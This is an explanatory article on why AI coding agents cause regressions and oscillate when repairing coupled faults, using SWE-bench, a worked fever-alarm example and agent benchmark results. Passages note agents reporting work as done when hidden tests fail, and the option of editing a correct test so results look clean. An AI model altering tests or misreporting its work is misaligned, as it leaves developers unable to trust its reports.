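# Regressions and oscillation when AI agents repair coupled faults

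## Faults, tests and the repair loop

A coding agent is an AI system, built around a large language model, that reads, edits and runs a program's source code. Developers use such agents to repair faults, among other tasks. A repair can leave the fault in place, break something that used to work (a regression), or expose a second fault that the first one was hiding. Two faults are coupled when the effect of repairing one depends on whether the other is still present. An agent that repairs coupled faults one at a time can oscillate, returning to an earlier state of the code and making the same changes again. Much of the vocabulary comes from human programmers, who faced most of these problems decades before language models existed.

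*How Bugs Are Born* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues) points out that developers use the word "bug" for both a fault, which is a defect in the code or configuration, and a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that the fault causes when the program runs. One fault may cause several failures, and one failure may have several faults behind it. A programmer sees the failure and has to work back to the fault. The repair is a patch, a file that lists which lines to delete and which to put in their place.

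Programmers check a patch by running tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A project's tests make up its test suite.

### One repair task and its tests

Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a handful of other characters. But in Python the final `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted "joe" followed by a line break as a valid username. Grosse reported the failure in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text, in both places where the pattern occurred.

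That report and its fix are now a task in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark whose method much of the research on coding agents uses. To build it, the researchers collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the updated tests with and without each human fix, and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch.

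The patch must then pass two sets of tests, and Django's current test file for usernames has examples of both kinds. One test checks that Django rejects a username ending in a line break. It fails with the old pattern, which accepts the name, and passes with the new one. A test that a repair must turn from failing to passing is called a fail-to-pass test. The same file also tests the rules for passwords, for instance that "12345678" is long enough when the minimum is eight characters. A change to the username pattern should not affect those rules, so this test passes before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which makes it a pass-to-pass test. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour, and a patch fails if it fails any test in either set. The agent sees none of these tests, so they are called hidden tests. The same scheme has since spread to other languages;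 *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), for example, describes a Java benchmark that uses it.

Passing every test shows only that a patched program behaves correctly in the cases tested. In the Django file, the two username tests list seven names that the program must accept, none of which contains an @ sign. A patch that fixed the line-break problem but accidentally dropped @ from the allowed characters would pass both tests, and the site would reject anyone who tried to sign up with an e-mail address as a username. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) says that tests can reveal deviations from expected behaviour but cannot demonstrate that faults are absent, and that what they reveal depends on how well the people who wrote them understood the program. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix edited, in projects that average 438,000 lines of code, so damage in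 a distant part of the program can go undetected.

Tests can also reject good patches. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers select 500 sounder tasks, under the name SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks from that set which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, a rate that does not carry over to the full 500 because the auditors picked tasks that the model had trouble with. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out, as in a task whose human fix had settled three issues while the description covered one. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the Django username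 task, reproduced the human fix. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The two-set design is still useful for studying regressions because it does not depend on a particular list of tasks.

### The agent's loop

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent's work as a sequence of actions, such as searching, editing, building and testing, in which the agent uses the result of each action to choose the next. A run on the Django task might go as follows.

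1. The agent reads the report and learns that usernames with a trailing line break get through.
2. It searches the project for the code that checks usernames and finds the pattern in two places.
3. It edits both lines.
4. It runs the tests already in the project, and perhaps a small one of its own that tries "joe" with a line break.
5. It reads the output. If something fails, it goes back to searching or editing with the error message in hand; if nothing does, it stops and hands over the patch.

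The designer of the program around the model decides how the repair loop ends. In simpler repair tools, the program stops as soon as the checks pass or when the number of attempts reaches a fixed limit, commonly three or five. Designers set the limit partly because a repair can introduce new faults and the loop might otherwise never end. The limit is usually a guess, so *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these tools with three low-cost models, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four. In the setup closest to ordinary chat, the share of completed tasks rose by 267% with the first repair, by 92% with the second and by about 12% with the third, each measured against the step before. After five to seven repairs, hardly anything changed. Kiecker and colleagues note that stronger models may need fewer rounds.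 These results are a poor guide to the damage repairs can cause, because a loop that stops as soon as the checks pass has no later round in which to break what it has fixed.

An agent on a SWE-bench task can't use the hidden tests to decide when to stop, so it has to rely on the tests it can see, the tests it writes and its own reading of the code. Some agents repair without tests and rely on their reading alone. If an agent reports the request as done and the hidden tests fail, the result is a silent miss. An agent can also run out of time, in which case Nashid and colleagues record an empty patch.

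The edited code always persists between rounds, but whether anything else does is a design choice. Many systems keep one running conversation, so the model can still see its earlier attempts and their error messages. Others write a new prompt for each round, and the model knows only what that prompt contains. One of the tools in the study by Kiecker and colleagues originally worked this way, and they converted it to a running conversation for their experiments. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter division for long maintenance jobs. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent compares the current code with the goal and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent programs from that list without working directly from the failing tests. A model that has the latest code and error, but no record of why an earlier version was abandoned, has little to stop it from writing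 that version again.

### Regressions, new faults and uncovered ones

Chen and colleagues say a regression occurs when a code change makes a previously passing test fail. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues define it as a feature that worked but stops working after a change. This second definition is more fundamental, but a computer can count regressions only by the first. The imagined patch that locks out e-mail addresses is a regression for anyone who runs a website, but a count based on those two username tests would miss it.

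Either way, calling a failure a regression identifies when the behaviour went wrong, but not which line is to blame. For example, a shop's sales report should skip cancelled orders, but its condition is reversed, so it skips all the valid ones instead. Later, the same code divides each order's price by its number of items. A test checks that the report does not crash on an empty order, and it passes because the program skips the order before reaching the division. When an agent corrects the condition, the program processes the empty order, divides by zero and fails the test. The agent's patch is correct, but it exposes an existing fault in the division that the first fault had masked.

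A patch that corrects the condition but contains a mistyped variable name on the next line may also make a passing test fail. The agent gets much the same signal in both cases, but it should rewrite a patch that introduced a fault, whereas it should keep a patch that exposed one and repair the second fault too. If it withdraws the correct patch to the sales report, the failing test passes again, but the report again leaves out valid orders.

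Dates alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues traced the origins of 116 bugs in two open-source projects and warn that a failure which first appears after a change need not come from that change. Their counterexamples have causes outside the code. For instance, a download feature in the search engine ElasticSearch broke about seven months after it was written because GitHub had changed the interface it relied on. The same reasoning applies to masked faults. The researchers also tested four automatic methods for finding the change that introduced a bug, and at most 63% of the changes flagged by any method were correct.

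### How often human repairs go wrong

The best-known figure for how often fixes introduce new defects comes from Frederick Brooks (1975), who wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. The book draws on the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, but Brooks gives no data or source for the figure, and it is best read as an experienced manager's estimate. His explanation has held up better than the figure: a fault appears as a local failure but often has effects across the whole system. A repairer who makes the smallest change that removes the failure will overlook those effects, especially when someone else wrote the code. Brooks concluded that, in theory, one should rerun every old test after every fix, which is the idea behind pass-to-pass tests.

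Belady and Lehman had data, though not on this rate. They followed OS/360 through more than twenty releases and recorded what share of its modules, the units from which the system was built, programmers had to touch for each one. The curve they fitted to release number *R* was

$$C_R = 0.14 + 0.0012\,R^2$$

which puts the share at about 14% at the start and 62% by the twentieth release. (An exponential curve fitted acceptably too, and they chose this one for its simplicity.) They suspected that hurried teams were removing the symptoms of faults and leaving the causes.

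Belady and Lehman built a model to explain such growth, in which faults pass through successive rounds of repair. Each round removes some faults and adds others. The model contains no measured values. They assume that the chance of adding a fault is above zero, and that programmers cannot detect some faults until they have repaired others. They then sort the faults by history: those left over from the original design, those created while repairing an original fault, those created while repairing a fault that an earlier repair had created, and so on. The number of possible histories doubles with every round. If one accepts this number as a measure of complexity, the system becomes harder to understand even if the total number of faults never rises.

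*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) measured how often fixes are incorrect. In a sample of fixes to released versions of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and had affected users. This overlaps with the lower end of Brooks's range but measures something else, because an incorrect fix may only have left part of the old fault in place. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower figure for new defects alone from the software-quality writer Capers Jones, who says that roughly 7% of repairs contain one, and more than 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. None of these numbers transfers directly to agents. The fixes that Yin and colleagues sampled had already reached users, whereas most studies of agents grade a patch that no one has yet reviewed.

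Unfamiliarity with the code contributed to the incorrect fixes. Developers who had never before touched the files they were changing wrote 27% of them. Of the common types of fault, concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another, were the hardest to fix correctly, and 39% of the fixes for them were incorrect. According to *Incorrect bug fixes*, a repair that stops two parts from changing the same data at once may leave each waiting for the other forever, or may reveal a bug that the original fault had hidden.

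## What makes two faults coupled

The correct patch to the sales report made a test fail, but it also left the report more accurate than before. With some pairs of faults, a correct patch leaves the program more dangerous. Take a fever alarm built from two functions:

```
def read_temperature(sensor):
    return sensor.celsius * 9 / 5 + 32    # fault A

def is_fever(reading):
    return reading >= 100.4               # fault B
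```

The specification requires all readings to be in degrees Celsius. `read_temperature` converts them to Fahrenheit (fault A), and `is_fever` compares them with 100.4 when it should use 38 (fault B). The device sounds its alarm whenever `is_fever` returns true for the latest reading. Because 38 °C is exactly 100.4 °F, the alarm goes off at the right moment despite both faults. But the display shows 98.6 instead of 37 for a healthy patient, and any other program that sends `is_fever` a temperature in Celsius gets false even when the patient has a fever.

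Four tests check the device. T1 and T4 each run one function alone, while T2 and T3 run the whole alarm.

| Version of the program | T1: the reading is 37.0 for a patient at 37.0 °C | T2: the alarm sounds at 39 °C | T3: the alarm stays silent at 37 °C | T4: `is_fever`, given 38.5, reports fever | Failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both faults present | fails | passes | passes | fails | 2 |
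| Only A repaired | passes | fails | passes | fails | 2 |
| Only B repaired | fails | passes | fails | passes | 2 |
| Both repaired | passes | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

Each single repair fixes one test and breaks another, so the number of failing tests stays at two. Nashid and colleagues score patches by "regression reduction", the number of failing tests before the patch minus the number after it. Both single repairs score 0, the same as a patch that only adds a blank line. An agent that uses this score to choose patches has no reason to keep either repair, and a rule that accepts only patches that lower the number of failing tests would reject both.

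Repairing only A and repairing only B score equally, but the consequences for a patient are very different. If the agent repairs only A, the device compares a Celsius reading with 100.4, which is above the boiling point of water, so the alarm can never sound. It stays silent even for a patient at 40 °C. The display now shows the right temperature for the first time, so the device looks as though somebody has just fixed it. If the agent repairs only B, the threshold becomes 38 °F, or about 3 °C, and the alarm sounds for every living patient. That is a nuisance, and staff may switch the device off, but they notice the problem at once.

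### The definition, test by test

Coupling can be defined exactly by looking at one test at a time. Choose a test and let *p* be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, with the faults still in the program given in brackets. Repairing A while B is present changes the result by *p*(B) − *p*(A,B). Repairing A after B has gone changes it by *p*(none) − *p*(A). The faults are coupled if, on at least one test, the difference between these two effects is not zero:

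$$I = p(\text{none}) - p(A) - p(B) + p(A,B)$$

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so if the effect of repairing A depends on B, the effect of repairing B depends on A to the same degree.

In the fever alarm, *I* is 0 for T1 and T4 and 1 for T2 and T3. Only the tests of the whole device reveal the coupling. Without them, the suite would show steady progress, from two failures to one to none, but the alarm would still not work after A was repaired.

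If a test passes once both faults are gone, there are five ways in which the two can be coupled on it:

| Both present | Only A repaired | Only B repaired | *I* | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | passes | 1 | A masks B (T2) |
| passes | passes | fails | 1 | B masks A (T3) |
| passes | fails | fails | 2 | the faults cancel on this one test |
| fails | fails | fails | 1 | the test needs both repairs |
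| fails | passes | passes | −1 | either repair is enough |

A definition based on the test suite as a whole can miss all this. Al-Bataineh's *Debugging the Undebuggable* first defines interacting faults broadly, as faults where the presence or repair of one affects how the other shows itself, whether tests reveal it, or whether a tool can repair it. The two faults in the fever alarm clearly meet this definition. But the paper then classifies pairs of faults with formulas that depend only on whether some test reveals each fault and what type of failure results, such as a crash or a logic error. In the alarm, T1 reveals A and T4 reveals B whether or not the other fault is present, and both faults cause logic errors throughout, so the formulas classify them as independent. An agent that relied on this classification would treat them as safe to repair one at a time.

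### Masked faults and compensating faults

Al-Bataineh illustrates masking with a program that crashes before it reaches code where a missing input check would cause a wrong calculation. Repairing the crash exposes the second failure.

Masking of this kind runs in one direction, so a safe order of repair exists. In the sales report, the division by zero did not mask the reversed condition. A programmer who repaired the division first would see no change in the tests, and repairing the condition would then make the report correct without breaking anything. But no test fails because of the division while the condition is still wrong, so an agent guided by failures will repair the condition first and cause a regression. It could find the safe order only by reading the code that will run once the condition is repaired.

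Compensating faults mask each other. In the fever alarm, A hides the effect of B at 39 °C, and B hides the effect of A at 37 °C. Repairing either fault first causes a failure that users did not have before, even though the repair adds no new fault to the code. The agent can avoid a bad intermediate version only by making both repairs in one patch.

The last row of the table, where either repair is enough, corresponds to what Al-Bataineh calls synergy, in which two faults are harmless separately but cause a failure together. The paper's formula for synergy cannot be satisfied as written, because it requires each fault both to cause and not to cause an observable failure on its own, but the explanation in words is clear. Repairing one fault reduces the number of failing tests and causes no regression, but it leaves the other fault in place with nothing to reveal it. A later change elsewhere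 in the program can then make the remaining fault cause a failure again.

Al-Bataineh describes a similar case, called cascading, in which one fault sends the program into code that it would not otherwise run, and that code contains a fault of its own. Suppose a faulty check rejects good sensor readings, and the device falls back on a backup routine that miscalculates. Repairing either fault makes the failure disappear. If only the check is repaired, the backup routine will still miscalculate when the sensor really breaks. If only the backup routine is repaired, the device will keep discarding good readings. Al-Bataineh warns that tools for locating faults may point to the backup routine, because the wrong number appears there.

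### Shared interfaces, shared state and impossible requirements

Masking and cancelling are patterns of test results, and their cause is often something that two pieces of code share. In the fever alarm, this is an interface, the number that one function passes to the other. Both functions use the same unit for that number, but the specification does not allow that unit.

Nashid and colleagues give more ordinary examples. An agent that renames a variable has to rename it everywhere the program uses it, and an agent that changes what inputs a function takes has to change every call to that function. If the agent misses one, the code does not compile, even if each edit is correct on its own. This kind of coupling is fairly benign because the compiler reports the broken link. The compiler would report no error in the fever alarm, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are both plain numbers.

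Shared state, a stored value that one piece of code writes and another reads, can also join two pieces of code. *Multi2Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Mockito, a Java library that creates stand-in objects for use in tests. A user could ask for a stand-in that supported extra interfaces or one that was serializable, meaning that the program can convert it to a stream of bytes and save it. Asking for both did not work, because the function that made the object serializable overwrote the list of extra interfaces.

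The developers' fix has two parts. In one file, the function now leaves the list alone and sets a flag to show that the user wants a serializable object. In another file, the code that builds the object reads the flag and adds serialization to whatever is already on the list. With only the first edit, the extra interfaces survive, but the object is no longer serializable because nothing acts on the flag. For this reason, Hu and colleagues argue that testing one part of such a patch on its own cannot show whether that part is correct. They have one agent choose the order of the edits. In the Mockito case, the edit that sets the flag should come first, so that whoever writes the other edit knows exactly what to read.

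Mockito's two requirements were incompatible under the old design, but the fix satisfied both. Some requirements conflict under any design. Suppose one test for the fever alarm requires it to sound at exactly 38.0 °C and another requires it to stay silent at that temperature. Every patch passes one test and fails the other, so a repair can only move the failure back and forth. The formula does not apply, because no program can have both problems repaired, which leaves *p*(none) without a value. The fault is in the requirements, so somebody has to change one of them.

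The two situations look alike in a repair loop because each patch fixes one test and breaks the other. Finding a single program that passes both tests proves that the requirements are compatible, and finding one input for which they specify different results, as with 38.0 °C, proves that they are not. Failing to find a joint solution after several attempts proves neither.

### How often faults interact

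Programs usually contain several faults at once. Defects4J is a collection of real faults from Java projects, and its creators isolated each one for separate study. In *Searching for Multi-Fault Programs in Defects4J*, An, Yoon and Yoo (2021) ran each fault's revealing tests on other versions of the same project and found that 311 of the 326 versions they studied contained between two and 24 faults. This shows only that the faults were present together, which is necessary but not sufficient for coupling.

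Most of the evidence on how faults interact comes from programs in which researchers deliberately planted faults. Experiments on more than 65,000 multi-fault versions of six programs revealed four types of interaction, and the most common was one fault obscuring the effects of another.

Another line of work, on software testing, suggests that masking is rare, but it uses "coupling" in a different sense. The "coupling effect" is the hypothesis that tests which detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect most combinations of them. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) use "fault coupling" for the exceptions, in which a set of tests detects the faults in isolation but not in combination. Both terms describe whether tests detect faults, not what happens when someone repairs one of them.

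In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce tested the hypothesis on 25 Java projects. They undid past changes one at a time in each project's latest version, kept every reversal that made a test fail, and then combined these reversals at random into 1,126 pairs. More than 99% of the tests that detected a fault in isolation also detected it in the pair. In 56 pairs, about 5%, the combination was harder to detect than its parts.

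The fever alarm is an exception by this measure. Each of its four tests fails when one of the faults is present alone, but only two still fail when both are present, which gives 50%.

The theory behind the experiment helps to explain the gap. Suppose one function passes its result to a second, and a fault in the first makes that result wrong. For a fault in the second function to hide the error, it has to turn the wrong input into the right output. If the second function can receive *m* different inputs and return *n* different outputs, there are $n^m$ possible versions of it. Requiring a particular output for one particular input leaves $n^{m-1}$ of them. If all versions are equally likely, the chance of masking is therefore

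$$\frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m} = \frac{1}{n}$$

This chance is tiny for a function that returns a number or text, but it is one in two for `is_fever`, which can return only true or false. It is also one in two for any other function with a yes-or-no result, such as whether to sound an alarm, accept a password or open a valve.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that real faults are not equally likely. Their random pairs probably understate the problem for faults that arise together, because the two reversals in a pair were usually unrelated. The faults in the fever alarm could easily have come from one programmer who thought in Fahrenheit when writing both functions. A consistent misunderstanding like this produces matching errors, which are the kind that cancel. The 99% figure also leaves out a common kind of coupling, in which a test fails whether one or both faults are present. The test detects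 the combination, but an agent that repairs one fault will see no improvement.

Researchers in automatic repair have measured that last pattern and call it epistasis, a term from genetics for when the effect of one mutation depends on another. Geneticists usually quantify it with the expression for *I* above, using an organism's fitness in place of a test result. Some repair tools imitate evolution by making random edits to a program and keeping the versions that pass more tests. *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used random edits to small C programs to look for positive epistasis, where edits do more good together than their separate effects would suggest. Such combinations were rare among all possible edits and produced only 4.63% of the repairs found, but they accounted for 62.5% of the unique repairs. Presumably the search kept rediscovering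 a few easy repairs that needed a single edit, while most of the distinct repairs needed two. A tool that tested each edit separately and discarded those that did not help would have missed the two-edit repairs.

A follow-up, *Combining Online Learning with Mutation-Based Stochastic Search to Repair Buggy Programs* (Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest, 2024), collected random edits that broke no existing test, then applied many at once. Repairs were on average 42.4 times as frequent at the best number of edits as with one edit in C programs, and 6.9 times as frequent in Java programs. But a batch of forty edits has about forty chances to include one that repairs the fault by itself, so much of the gain could have arisen without any interaction between edits. The method did find some repairs that needed several edits. These figures don't carry over to coding agents, which choose their edits by reading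 the code.

### Hard cases

Two faults in the same function can be independent. Suppose `is_fever` also warned of dangerously low temperatures, and both of its thresholds were wrong. A feverish patient triggers only the first comparison and a very cold one only the second, so repairing either threshold fixes its own tests whether or not the other has been repaired. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) argues that for one fault to mask another, the program normally has to carry an effect from one location to the other, and that masking becomes more likely the more often it does so. In the paper's example, the program always uses a value from one line in the next, but uses it in a later line only when another variable is even. A fault in the next line is therefore more likely than one in the later line to mask an error in that value. By the same reasoning,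 two faults in distant files can be coupled if one file uses what the other computes.

A test can also couple faults that are independent in the program. If a single test checks the fever threshold and then the low-temperature threshold, it fails until both are right. On that test *I* equals 1, so the definition counts the faults as coupled. This is reasonable because neither repair alone makes the test pass, so an agent that has only this test faces the same difficulty as with any other coupled pair. This kind of coupling is much easier to remove, though, because splitting the test in two is enough and the program doesn't have to change.

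It can be unclear whether a program has one fault or two. Hu and colleagues report that nearly half of the 835 bugs in a later edition of Defects4J needed edits in more than one place. Many of these are best described as one fault with a scattered repair. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a function that should swap two values with the line `x,y = y,x` but instead has `x,y = x,y`, which does nothing. The lines differ in two places, and correcting only one gives `x,y = y,y` or `x,y = x,x`, both of which lose a value that the faulty version kept. Gopinath and colleagues treat the two differences as one fault because no one can split the function into two steps with one error in each.

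A practical way to tell two faults from one fault that needs two edits is to check whether each edit satisfies some requirement on its own. In the fever alarm, the specification fixes the units of both the reading and the threshold, so repairing A satisfies T1 and repairing B satisfies T4, which makes them two faults. Mockito's users did not ask for a flag, and recording one has no effect until other code reads it, so the two edits there repair one fault. The answer depends on the specification as much as on the code. If the fever alarm's specification did not fix the units inside the device, and the display were labelled in Fahrenheit, the program would have no fault. The distinction often matters little for an agent, because the formula applies equally well when A and B stand for two missing edits, and an agent that makes only one of them runs the same risk.

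A test can also contain a fault. Suppose someone wrote a fifth test for the alarm by running the old program and copying its output, so the expected reading for a patient at 37.0 °C is 98.6. The test passes while fault A is present. When the agent repairs A, the test fails, which is usually counted as a regression. The test also fails if only the expected value is corrected. It passes again only when both are corrected, so the fault in the program and the fault in the test compensate for each other, with *I* equal to 2.

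The fifth test also contradicts T1, which expects 37.0 for the same patient. No program can pass both tests, so an agent that is not allowed to edit tests cannot resolve the contradiction. An agent that is allowed to edit them can either correct the fifth test or change T1 to expect 98.6, and the test results are equally clean either way. Only the specification, which requires Celsius, establishes that the fifth test is the wrong one.

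## How often a single repair breaks working code

A repair can break working code because the fault is coupled to another, or because the agent makes a plain mistake. Studies of agents rarely separate the two. The closest breakdown covers changes by human developers. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 regressions from Java and Python projects and sorted them by cause. In 139 cases the change broke the code it had edited, in 50 it broke unedited code elsewhere, and in 7 it exposed a masked fault. The other four were too complicated to classify. If agents resemble human developers in this respect, masked faults account for a small share of their regressions.

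*SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a typical mistake. Django sometimes has to rebuild a tuple, which is a fixed sequence of values. Python builds an ordinary tuple from a single list, but a named tuple, in which every value has a name, from separate values. Django's code worked only for ordinary tuples. The agent changed it to pass the values separately, which fixed named tuples but broke ordinary ones. The test for the original bug then passed, but five tests that had passed before the change failed. The human fix checks the type of tuple and passes the values in the form it needs.

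### What each measure counts

A patch that breaks working code scores zero on SWE-bench, the same as a patch that does nothing. *TDAD* (2026) points out that the benchmark's software runs the pass-to-pass tests, but the public rankings leave out the results. Readers of the rankings therefore can't tell which agents' failed patches also break working code.

Researchers have proposed finer measures, and each of them hides something. Suppose a task has 10 fail-to-pass tests and 100 pass-to-pass tests:

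| Patch | Resolved | Share of all tests passing | Fix Rate | Regression reduction | Working tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 9 tests, breaks none | no | 99% | 90% | 9 | 0 |
| Repairs all 10, breaks 1 | no | 99% | 0% | 9 | 1 |
| Repairs all 10, breaks 10 | no | 91% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Adds a blank line | no | 91% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The share of tests that pass makes an agent look better than other measures do, because most tests pass before the agent changes anything. In a pilot for *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Claude Code attempted five SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from one astronomy library. On average, 80% of the hidden tests passed, but the agent resolved only one task, and its average regression rate was 15%. Five tasks are too few to estimate either rate for agents in general.

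Fix Rate comes from Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, a benchmark of 48 tasks in which an agent has to take a Python project from one release to the next. A typical task is far larger than one in SWE-bench, with an average of 81 fail-to-pass and 793 pass-to-pass tests. For one task,

$$\text{Fix Rate} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{fail-to-pass tests that now pass}}{\text{all fail-to-pass tests}} & \text{if every pass-to-pass test still passes}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

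A patch earns partial credit on Fix Rate only if it breaks nothing. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, for example, each resolved 2.08% of the tasks when run in the agent software OpenHands, but their average Fix Rates were 4.65% and 2.08%. GLM-4.7 scored highest, using a different agent program, SWE-agent, with 39.58% resolved and a Fix Rate of 45.87%. None of these numbers can be converted into a regression rate, because a score of zero on a task may mean that the agent repaired nothing, or that it repaired all 81 tests and broke one of the other 793.

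Le and colleagues also publish separate fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass rates for 11 models. Models with a higher rate on one tend to have a lower rate on the other, probably because of how the researchers calculated the rates. GPT-5's two rates in OpenHands, 65.68% and 34.32%, add up to exactly 100%, and for most of the other models the sum matches the share of patches that could be applied to the code. Independent pass rates would not normally add up this way, so the pattern is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that a model working harder on the new behaviour may be more likely to break the old.

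Regression reduction, the net fall in failing tests, is less strict than Fix Rate and gives partial credit. But the tests a repair fixes offset the tests it breaks, as in the third row of the table and in both single repairs of the fever alarm.

The simplest alternative is to count the patches that break at least one existing test. *TensorBench* (2026) does this for agents working on a compiler-based framework for tensors, the arrays of numbers used in machine learning. Claude 4.6 broke existing tests in 27.1% of its patches and Claude 4.7 in 16.1%. For three successive versions of Codex, the rates were 28.1%, 36.7% and 23.6%. The second version broke existing tests more often than the first, even though it completed more tasks. The paper contrasts TensorBench with bug-fix benchmarks, so these rates may not apply to repairs.

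Even this count can miss damage to the repair itself. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised patches for SWE-bench Verified without running any tests. In two cases, the revised patch failed the original fail-to-pass test, although all the pass-to-pass tests still passed (40 in one case and 25 in the other).

### Four agents on 404 bugs

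Nashid and colleagues measured regressions in repairs that need edits in several places. Their benchmark, PolyHunk, has 404 bugs whose human fix changed at least two separate blocks of code, known as hunks. Of these, 372 come from Java projects and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. Four agents each attempted every bug, for a total of 1,616 runs. The Java runs took place between September and November 2025, and the Python runs in April and May 2026.

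| Agent | Model | Bugs repaired | Average regression reduction | Patches that increased the number of failing tests | Worst patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | +2.17 | 1.7% | 80 more failures |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 87.4% | +2.16 | 2.5% | 47 more failures |
| Gemini-CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | −2.10 | 11.3% | 488 more failures |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | −1.50 | 10.4% | 543 more failures |

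A bug counts as repaired only if no available test fails afterwards, so any patch that broke a working test must be among the unsuccessful ones. Claude Code's patches left no failures in 92.8% of cases, so at most 7.2% broke a working test. At least 1.7% did, because they left more tests failing than before. For Codex, the range is 2.5% to 12.6%. For the two weaker agents, the ranges are too wide to be much use.

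Nashid and colleagues conclude that Gemini-CLI and Qwen Code introduce one to two new test failures per attempt on average, but these averages don't reflect a typical attempt because a single patch accounts for much of each one. Most of Qwen Code's patches (58.1%) left the number of failing tests unchanged. Without the one patch that added 543 failures, its average would be about −0.1, where a negative number means more failing tests. Without its worst patch, Gemini-CLI's average would rise from −2.10 to about −0.8. These agents stand out for the occasional patch that breaks many tests, and Nashid and colleagues recommend mandatory human review for agents whose results vary this much.

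The regression figures also leave out patches that do not compile, which are 25 of Gemini-CLI's and none of Claude Code's. Unlike on an ordinary SWE-bench task, the prompt for the Java bugs gave the agents the commands for running the tests and told them to leave no test failing. The regressions in the table therefore remained after the agents had a chance to find them. With hidden tests, the agents would probably have repaired fewer bugs and broken more working code. All four models are now more than a year old. The two weaker agents also used much cheaper models than Claude Code did, so the table does not fairly compare the companies' agent software.

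#### Does it matter how scattered the edits are?

Nashid and colleagues describe each human fix in two ways. Hunk divergence measures how different its edits are from one another. For a fix *P* with *n* hunks,

$$\text{Div}(P) = \ln(n)\cdot\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{Div}(h_i,h_j)$$

Each pair of hunks gets a score between 0 and 1, based on how much the two differ in wording and grammatical structure and whether they are in different files. The sum and the fraction before it average these scores over all pairs, and the logarithm makes the result grow with the number of hunks. With an average pair score of 0.5, a fix with two hunks has a divergence of 0.35 and a fix with ten has 1.15.

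Spatial proximity has no formula. It sorts fixes into five classes by how far apart the edits are:

| Class | Location of the edits | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini-CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | one method | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| Cluster | one file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Orbit | several files in one package | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Sprawl | distant files or packages | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
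| Fragment | all over the project | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

Distance matters less than one might expect. Codex did better on edits in distant packages than on edits in a single file, and its low score in the last class is based on only 15 bugs. Divergence is a more consistent predictor. For every agent, the median divergence was lower among repaired bugs (0.31 to 0.40) than among the others (0.45 to 0.47). All four agents failed to repair the same 12 bugs. In seven of those, at least one agent edited every file that the human fix edited but still could not work out what to change.

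Neither measure captures coupling, since edits can be independent within one function or coupled across distant files. Finding out how many of the 404 bugs involve coupled edits would require applying each part of the human fix alone and running the tests.

#### Editing without testing

Gemini-CLI's unsuccessful runs show a pattern that Nashid and colleagues call over-modification. In successful runs, 25.8% of its actions changed code and 23.2% ran tests. In unsuccessful runs, the shares were 42.9% and 17.5%. The most common three-action sequence in successful runs was edit, compile and test. In unsuccessful runs it was three edits in a row, which made up 11.55% of three-action sequences, compared with 4.50% in successful runs. An agent that edits repeatedly before testing has several changes to check when a test fails.

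Harder bugs may lead to both untested edits and failures, so the untested edits may not have caused the failures. Claude Code, by contrast, edited less and searched the code more when it failed.

With better information about the code, two of the weaker agents repaired more bugs but also did more damage on average. Nashid and colleagues gave them a search tool called Maple and ran them on 82 of the bugs. Gemini-CLI repaired 47 instead of 39, but its average regression reduction fell from −0.96 to −1.78. Qwen Code repaired 26 instead of 24, and its average fell from −1.30 to −1.62. With only 82 bugs, one or two bad patches could account for either fall.

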